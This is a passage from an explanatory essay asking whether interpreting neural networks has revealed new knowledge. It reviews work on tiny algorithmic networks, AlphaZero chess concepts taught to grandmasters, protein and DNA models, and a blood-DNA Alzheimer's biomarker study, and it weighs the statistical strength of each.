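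The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a stricter test. For ARC, explaining a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights instead of estimating it by trying examples. A full explanation must also leave no more unexplained coincidences than training could have introduced. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has worked hard on one with 432 weights but has not succeeded.

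ARC made some progress on the larger network. Of its 16 neurons, two together track the largest number so far, a third compares that maximum with the latest number, and two more track the largest number when one recent entry is left out. Leaving out an entry helps find the second-largest number, because the maximum changes only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of them to a role. Irregular structure can be an obstacle as well as size. Nanda's transformer has more than 200,000 weights, but its regular, repeating structure made it much easier to describe.

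### Turning networks into code

These explanations took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate it with a program called MIPS. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry forward a set of numbers called the hidden state.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and checks whether the hidden states fall into a regular pattern. For example, if the states took the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS would detect that all the gaps are multiples of 1.5 and relabel the states 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are whole numbers or bits, it can list how each state leads to the next, search for the shortest formula that fits the list, and write the result as Python code.

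For adding binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program is the "ripple-carry adder", the method taught in school of passing each column's carry to the next. Michaud and colleagues then used a separate verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than the network had seen.

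MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which had to work out each rule from sample lists, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, so between them they solved 43. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only ten-item samples, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples at a time. It is also weak evidence about today's much stronger language models. MIPS failed when hidden states were noisy or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity. It could extract a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8.

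Later work has applied the idea to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a transformer designed to make this possible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from ordinary small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. A literal translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method simplifies it, often into a short program that a person can read. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) finds code that can replace a substantial fraction of the attention heads in language models without changing their behaviour much. This explains only parts of those models.

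### A network trained on atomic nuclei

Everything so far concerns rules that people wrote down beforehand. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, tried measurements of nature instead. They trained networks on data for 3,363 atomic nuclei. Given the number of protons $Z$ and neutrons $N$, a network had to predict properties such as the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Physicists have had a good approximate formula for this since 1935:

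$$E = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z)$$

Here $A = N + Z$, and the constants $a_V$, $a_S$, $a_C$ and $a_A$ come from experiments. The first term, for volume, accounts for the greater energy of larger nuclei. The next three correct for the surface, the repulsion between protons, and any imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons. Protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, so the last term depends on whether $Z$ and $N$ are odd or even.

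Kitouni and colleagues plotted the network's internal codes for the numbers of protons and neutrons along the directions in which they varied most. The codes formed a spiral staircase. Lengthening the spiral shifted the predicted energy by a constant amount, much as the volume term would. The codes for odd and even numbers were also separate, as the pairing term would suggest. In the layer before the output, the researchers found patterns resembling the volume and pairing terms, and a stepped pattern that the 1935 formula doesn't contain. The stepped pattern looked like the correction from the nuclear shell model, a later theory in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable.

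Plots like these can show waves even when the data contain none, so Kitouni and colleagues looked for other evidence that the patterns mattered. A few of the plotted directions were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy. All the networks fitted their training data very well, but those that more clearly separated odd from even tended to do better on nuclei outside that data.

The study shows that a network can learn real physics from data, and that researchers can recognise some of that physics inside the network. But they identified the patterns by comparing them with terms physicists already had, which can't identify a term nobody has thought of. Kitouni and colleagues say they fully described how the network predicts binding energy. That seems too strong, because they also report that the network improves on the shell model in ways they had not yet decoded.

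Researchers applied a program that searches for equations to the network's last layer and found one new formula, which predicts binding energy better than the 1935 formula. The same search did less well when applied directly to the data, so the network had organised the information usefully. However, the new formula is harder to interpret than the old one.

### How much of this was new to people?

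The arithmetic networks used trigonometric identities, matrices for groups and the Chinese remainder theorem, all of which long predate neural networks. The novelty was mostly in how the networks used them. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their matrix method as an algorithm, and Kitouni and colleagues call the midpoint trick a new visual algorithm for modular addition. Neither is much use to a person, who can add two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The methods presumably suit networks because training changes weights in tiny steps, and a point can move smoothly round a circle, whereas 113 is either subtracted or not.

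Networks may still have something new to teach, because these tests covered only tasks that people could already do, including MIPS's 62. Researchers picked them because they knew the answers and could check their explanations. A bigger worry is that the explanations depended on already having the right mathematics. Nanda and colleagues saw the circles using Fourier analysis, a standard way of splitting a signal into waves. Stander and colleagues matched neurons to card checks by searching through all 156 subgroups of the five-card group, which mathematicians had already catalogued. Even with those advantages, they found the project "quite challenging". Researchers would have no such catalogue to search if a network used mathematics that nobody had developed.

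So far, people have learned more about networks than about arithmetic from these studies, but what they have learned about networks can be useful. ARC's smallest example network has 10 weights and picks out the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC traced the errors to pairs of quantities that should have been equal but differed by about one part in 2,000. Knowing this, ARC wrote a version by hand that makes no errors.

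## Can people be taught what a superhuman chess player knows?

The most direct attempt so far to teach people concepts from a neural network used AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained entirely through games against itself. Four grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate concepts found inside AlphaZero. Afterwards they chose its moves more often in new positions than they had before studying, though it is less clear that they learned the concepts.

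### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Researchers first checked whether AlphaZero shared any ideas with people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes to look for human chess concepts in the network's activations. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from formulas in Stockfish, a chess engine programmed by hand. The probes recovered many of these concepts fairly well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, and then became much easier.

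AlphaZero also learned piece values similar to those people use. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted the network's assessment of a position from how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

But human concepts described only part of the network. The probes' accuracy usually stopped improving about halfway through the 20 layers, so the later layers were doing something else. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into components without using human labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. They ended by asking, "Can we go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new?"

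### From a preferred line of play to a concept vector

Five of the same researchers studied this question with Lisa Schut in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, called a concept vector. A probe needs labelled examples to find this vector, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have, so the researchers used AlphaZero's preferences instead.

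AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and its search follows the suggestions several moves ahead. The result is one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for a vector $v$ that solves

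$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the same for an inferior line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the lines, and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest point at which an inferior line can branch off. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, favours vectors that use few activations, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to require a positive gap between the two sides. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero's preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

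As a toy example, suppose a layer has three activations and the required gap is at least 1. The preferred line's activations minus the inferior line's are (1, 2, 0) after one move and (1, −1, 1) after two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5) both work, because each scores the preferred line higher by 1 both times. The method chooses (1, 0, 0) because its entries add up to 1 rather than 2.

The real layers have thousands of activations, so it is easy to find a vector that fits one position by accident. Other vectors represent ideas that people already know. Most of the work was therefore deciding which vectors to discard.

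### Which concepts are teachable and new?

To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected "prototypes", which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher on the vector than an inferior line at every step. They set some prototypes aside for testing and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the final version on the remaining prototypes, then tested it on the ones they had set aside. For comparison, they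 trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the remaining ones, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from human games, and worked out a set of basic directions, $u_1^h, u_2^h, \dots$, from which those activations could be built. They did the same for AlphaZero's games, which gave $u_1^a, u_2^a, \dots$. The novelty score compares how well the first $k$ directions of each set can rebuild the concept vector:

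$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

The $\beta$'s and $\gamma$'s are the amounts of each direction that give the best fit. Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). The human direction then leaves an error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and AlphaZero's leaves $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the novelty score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

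They also compared the number of independent directions, or rank, in each set of activations. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% higher. In the layer that chooses moves, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The ranks of the raw positions were nearly equal (730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's), so greater variety on the board doesn't seem to explain the difference.

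Both measures are indirect evidence of knowledge that people lack. They compare AlphaZero's games with human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea and rarely get to use it, or reject it as too risky. The network also trained only on AlphaZero's games, so it may distinguish more finely between positions of the kind it trained on. Showing people the concepts was a better test of whether they already knew them.

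### Four grandmasters

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four hold or have held a world championship title. Kramnik had also co-written the 2022 study of AlphaZero, so he already knew its play unusually well.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two players had the same set of concepts. In phase 1, the players chose a move in each position and explained their thinking. In phase 2, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

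| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper lists the fourth player's second score as 7 out of 15 but the gain as 6 percentage points, a gain that would fit a score of 7 out of 16 (44%). Either way, all four players improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

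### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in some detail. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3 (9.Be3), a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all.

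White now has the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6. Four moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points of material for 6 on the usual scale. White gets no immediate attack in return and continues developing pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

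The grandmaster was already familiar with provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Provoking a weakness to make a slow queen sacrifice work seems to be new. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the quiet move "useful" but described the pawn advance that follows as "not natural".

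It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but they admit that their descriptions may not capture it fully. They also found links between the concept vector and the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing material, but these are so common in chess that they don't help much in explaining the new concept.

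### How strong is the evidence of learning?

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. The standard error seems too low. The changes for the 13 concepts are all whole numbers, of which 8 are positive, 3 are zero and 2 are negative. With an average of 0.85, their standard error must be at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, not seven as the published figure implies.

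A cruder test ignores the size of the changes. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split of 8 to 2 or more lopsided would occur about 11% of the time. One player also accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The improvement is probably more than luck, but the study is too small to be sure, and the paper calls the result a proof of concept.

The puzzles in phase 3 may also have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which rules out systematic bias, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept. A control group that solved the same two sets of puzzles without the lesson in between would have shown how much this mattered.

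Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct could also cause problems, because its choice can reflect the accidents of one training run. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero on the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening where Black has two main replies that many players consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the other. This is less of a worry for the puzzles, because the Ruy Lopez probabilities were the networks' first suggestions, before any search, and the concept study could leave out lines that the search rated about equally. In the bishop example, the difference between the two moves is also concrete enough for a strong player to check.

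### Did they learn concepts or a style?

Even if the grandmasters did learn something, it may not have been the 13 concepts. AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between sides of the board. After seeing a dozen of its solutions, a player might consider strange-looking moves more seriously, and so find more of AlphaZero's moves without grasping any particular concept.

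Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search routinely for non-obvious ideas and so are harder to influence in this way. The uneven results support their argument a little. A general taste for strange-looking moves should have helped with every concept, yet scores failed to rise on 5 of the 13. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance could explain the difference between concepts.

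The Lichess post raises a different doubt. Strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster may well have considered provoking the pawn, but the case for it depends partly on a queen sacrifice four moves later. AlphaZero's search examines far more lines than any person can. On this view, the grandmasters lacked calculating power, which lessons can't provide.

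This objection seems right about some of the phase 1 mistakes, but it doesn't explain the improvement, since nobody learns to calculate much better from 12 examples. More likely, the players already knew the component ideas and learned that certain unnatural moves were worth calculating. That would be useful, and chess players might fairly call it a concept, but it is less than learning an idea for which people had no equivalent.

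The experiment with student networks shows how to test this. Students that trained on the prototypes of one concept also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and by more than students that trained on random positions. So the prototypes taught the networks something general as well as the concept. The equivalent test with people would be to show some grandmasters the prototypes and others equally surprising AlphaZero moves that share no concept, then give everyone the same new puzzles. The researchers did not run this comparison.

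The same comparison would show what looking inside the network contributed. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. The concept vectors only determined which positions they saw. Go players have improved by studying AI moves without access to a network's internals, so the question is whether the vectors selected better lessons than someone could have chosen by looking for AlphaZero's most surprising good moves.

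Knowledge taught by example is also hard to pass on. A grandmaster who has absorbed a pattern can use it, but without a statement of the idea, it is hard to explain the pattern in a textbook or notice when it doesn't apply. Schut and colleagues chose examples partly because chess coaches already teach this way, and partly to avoid misleading descriptions.

### Later work on chess

No replication of the grandmaster study seems to have been published, but several groups have taken up parts of it. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies a similar comparison of good and bad lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder to separate features that both lines share from features that distinguish them. The features Poupart illustrates involve familiar ideas, such as protecting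 pieces and threatening with a rook. The separation was weak. On a measure where guessing would give about 0.5, a probe for telling good lines from bad ones scored 0.57 with the distinguishing features and 0.54 with the shared features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines the mechanism of a newer Leela network in more detail by replacing both its attention and MLP layers with sparse substitutes.

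There is also some reason to doubt that a network's chess knowledge applies widely. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays at an Elo rating of 2750 in ordinary chess, but closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. At least some of its knowledge must therefore depend on familiar set-ups. Nobody knows whether AlphaZero's concepts have the same limitation, because AlphaZero is a different program and the grandmaster study used only standard positions.

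In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) supply the verbal statements that the grandmasters never received, but derive them from an engine's moves and evaluations without looking inside the engine. A language model proposes a "motif", such as having two bishops against one, and writes a short program to detect it. The method keeps a motif if it occurs more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why the engine rates one move above another, the method selects motifs that tend to appear after the better move and not after the worse one.

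Press and Golubev also tested for a mistake that anyone learning from a few examples could make. Language models that only looked at some positions before proposing an explanation often picked an irrelevant detail, such as Black having a pawn on d6. Press and Golubev caught these mistakes by adding near misses, which are positions that follow the good line for a while and then lose the advantage through a weaker move. They scored each motif by its lowest accuracy across good positions, bad positions and near misses. The best model's average score was 0.03 when it answered directly and 0.30 with their method. A grandmaster learning a concept from four prototypes could make the same kind of error, although a grandmaster knows much better which details matter.

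Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred those from the new method 60% of the time, though the margin of error includes 50%. Club players already know many of the motifs, such as a lead in material and the bishop pair. The titled players judged the explanations but didn't study them and take a test afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether statements teach better than examples.

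Been Kim, the senior author of the grandmaster study, has since proposed a more interactive approach with Hewitt and colleagues, in which people learn a language model's concepts through conversation and the model keeps track of what the person understands (*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, 2025). AlphaZero can't hold a conversation, but Schut and colleagues had already suggested letting players try their own moves against it to see why their preferred moves fail.

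DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can't repeat the search for concepts exactly. But they could repeat the lessons, because the paper's supplement includes every puzzle the grandmasters saw. With enough strong players and a control group, they could test whether people can learn the concepts.

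## Have models trained on scientific data revealed anything new about nature?

Researchers have also looked for new ideas inside models trained on proteins, DNA and blood samples. These ideas are harder to check than chess ideas, which anyone can play out, because testing them takes a laboratory or a clinic. Researchers have mostly found biology that people already knew. They have also produced many hypotheses, but few have been tested in experiments. The evidence for the best-known candidate for a real discovery, a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in the blood, comes from a test with 25 people.

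### Known biology inside protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. Protein language models treat the chain as text. One of the most studied, ESM-2, learned by predicting hidden amino acids, without any labels for what the proteins do.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, and turned the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of proteins, such as the places where a protein binds another molecule. For each feature and label they calculated

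$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of feature-activating amino acids that carry the label. Recall, $R$, is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. Counting regions instead of single amino acids can greatly change a feature's score. For example, one feature responds to just two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, and counting by region gives it a score of 1. If every amino acid counted separately, its recall would be 0.011 and its score about 0.02.

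In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 for some label, while no layer had more than 46 such neurons. The features covered 143 labels and the neurons only 15, so ESM-2 probably stores most of these concepts in superposition. Simon and Zou also shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, much as Kim and colleagues had done with saliency maps. Hundreds of features from the shuffled model still matched single types of amino acid, but none matched the biological labels, so the biological features depend on what ESM-2 learned.

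An intervention showed that the model uses at least a few of these features. In collagen, the protein that strengthens skin and tendons, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features respond to this pattern. Simon and Zou hid the amino acid three positions after a glycine. When they turned up the three features at that glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position. Turning up features that respond to any glycine affected only the prediction at the position where they were turned up.

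Other work on protein models has produced similar results. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* also studied ESM-2 and found features that match known protein families and functions. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest attention in earlier protein models linked amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review cautions that this doesn't prove that a model relies on the folded shape. Even so, Posner and colleagues consider protein models a promising case for interpretability, unlike models of single cells and planetary orbits.

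### Leads that await an experiment

Comparing features with Swiss-Prot can only identify concepts already in Swiss-Prot, and fewer than 20% of the features matched any of them. The rest could be noise, finer versions of known concepts, or something new. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features and scored the descriptions much as Cunningham and colleagues had done with GPT-4. The median correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good. But Claude based its descriptions on existing information about the proteins, so they are more likely to extend known categories than to introduce new ones.

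Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a particular amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, and found a Nudix motif recorded there. The model had led them to a label missing from Swiss-Prot, but biologists already knew about the motif.

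Simon and Zou went further with a feature found in a family of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot marks binding sites right next to the amino acids that activate the feature. Simon and Zou therefore proposed binding sites at the matching positions in enzymes without such labels. A laboratory could test this new prediction by changing the amino acids at the proposed sites and measuring whether the enzyme still binds its target, but Simon and Zou did not do so.

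*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports similar progress with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The features associated with heat resistance included some for amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, and others for amino acids that nobody had studied for this purpose. The paper calls the latter "candidate" stabilisers. Leads like these could save a lot of work, because finding a functional pattern by experiment is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short linear motifs, a common type of functional pattern, contained only about 350 in 2025.

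Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has since carried out a much larger search, finding 16,384 features in ESMC, the successor to ESM-2. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* explains how researchers can use these features to search a map of 6.8 billion proteins for relationships that the amino-acid sequences alone no longer show.

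*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used these features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 types. A simple classifier got 85.6% right. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding known proteins with similar sequences, got 80.5%, partly because it found no relative for 123 of the 974 test proteins. In a harder test, the researchers withheld a whole type of enzyme during training, then tried to predict which of seven broad classes its members belonged to. Predictions from the features were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a method based on short stretches of sequence and 14.3% for guessing.

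These results suggest that the features could help with unfamiliar enzymes, but some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Hu, Cheng and colleagues report that one version of the classifier put the right type among its top five guesses 88.5% of the time, but the breakdown by similarity to known enzymes implies about 70%. They also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins as possible enzymes awaiting experiments, but they found these by searching existing annotations for words associated with enzymes, not by using ESMC's features.

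Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMFold2, a model from the same family that builds on ESMC, designed proteins that bind tightly to five targets involved in cancer and immune disease, and that laboratory tests showed the proteins work. This result is useful, but getting it did not require anyone to understand the model.

### The tree of life in a genome model

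Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, worked with the institute to split the model's activations into features. *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, a Goodfire page aimed at customers, reports features for DNA sequence, structure and function. It also reports that the tree of life, the family tree of all species, appears in the activations as a curved surface.

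Evo 2's geometric representation of evolutionary relationships is striking, but biologists already had an evolutionary tree. To learn something new from Evo 2, they would have to find a species that it places differently from the accepted tree, and then show with other evidence that Evo 2's placement is right.

A later project goes beyond known biology. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic used Evo 2's internals to predict which human genetic variants cause disease, and published predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database. Goodfire reports state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 of them. The predictions come with suggested mechanisms, which AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes as hypotheses and "research outputs, not diagnoses". When Goodfire announced the collaboration, it disclosed that the Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

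### Fragments of DNA in the blood

Goodfire's strongest claim to a discovery concerns Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and these carry traces of the cells they came from. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to certain DNA letters to help control which genes are active, and the pattern of tags, or methylation, differs between, say, a neuron and a white blood cell. The length of a piece can also be informative. DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which protect it from being cut. About 147 letters fit around the core of a spool, and a typical piece has about 167 because it includes some of the DNA that links one spool to the next.

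Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each a DNA letter or a mark for a methyl group. Prima Mente then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades's activations, using more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half of the people had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The classifier summarizes the fragments from each of several hundred regions of the genome, then combines the summaries into one prediction per person.

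The classifier worked well, but nobody knew which properties of the DNA it relied on. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* describes Prima Mente as a customer that had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test specific biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) and move towards regulatory approval.

The two companies published their answer in January 2026 in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Probes on Pleiades's last layer accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered its position in the genome less accurately. To find out which information the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much the prediction would change if each feature became slightly more active. Nine features accounted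 for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

They also plotted how the activations change with fragment length and found a U-shaped curve. They took its bends as a sign that Pleiades represents some lengths, including 147 and 167 letters, more precisely than others. This claim is hard to assess because the write-up describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

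### A simpler classifier

If length is what matters, a much simpler classifier that uses only length should also detect the disease. The researchers chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to go around a nucleosome's core. They calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. For each person, they replaced the raw values with rankings of the regions, to reduce the effect of differences in how laboratories handled the samples.

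With 2,478 candidate measures and 81 people, some measures will separate the patients from the healthy people by chance. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the 11 measures that proved useful in at least 90 of them. This only partly solves the problem, because every resample comes from the same 81 people, and a chance pattern in the original group will show up in most of them. The more important test was on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

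The researchers scored the classifier by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a patient} > \text{score of a healthy person})$$

Suppose a classifier scores two patients 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, it ranks three correctly and one wrongly, since the patient with 0.4 scores below the healthy person with 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

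For comparison, the researchers used the same procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. They also combined these measures with length.

| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
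| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### What can 25 people show?

The interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 (almost useless) to 0.95 (excellent). Still, the result is probably not pure luck, because if 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, a classifier that guessed at random would score 0.78 or more only about 1% of the time.

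Goodfire's claim that length works better than methylation is much less certain. The intervals overlap a lot. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap of 0.23 would be about 1.4 standard errors, which isn't enough to rule out chance. The errors may not be independent, because both classifiers were scored on the same people, but Goodfire gives no interval for the difference. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 when the other measures are added is smaller still, and the best of six results on 25 people tends to look a little better than it really is.

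Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's and could help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But a classifier that had picked up some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's data, so the result doesn't help much in deciding whether the signal is real.

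Such quirks are a serious concern with DNA in blood. For instance, if a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. Using rankings within each person should remove some of these effects, but perhaps not all. Goodfire acknowledges that its methods show what drives a model's predictions, but not whether this reflects the disease or how the data were collected.

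According to the study, validation in larger groups was under way, but no results seem to have appeared since. Goodfire's list of its research up to June 2026 includes no follow-up. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Pleiades is being used in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. The clinical study could show whether the full model helps patients, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether fragment length is the reason.

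GEN also reports that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These are the company's figures, and they may not be comparable with an AUROC. Doctors can already order tests based on proteins alone. Thompson (2026) reports in *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* that US regulators cleared one in August 2026 for people with symptoms. A test based on fragment length would have to improve on these protein tests or add to them.

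### Was it a discovery?

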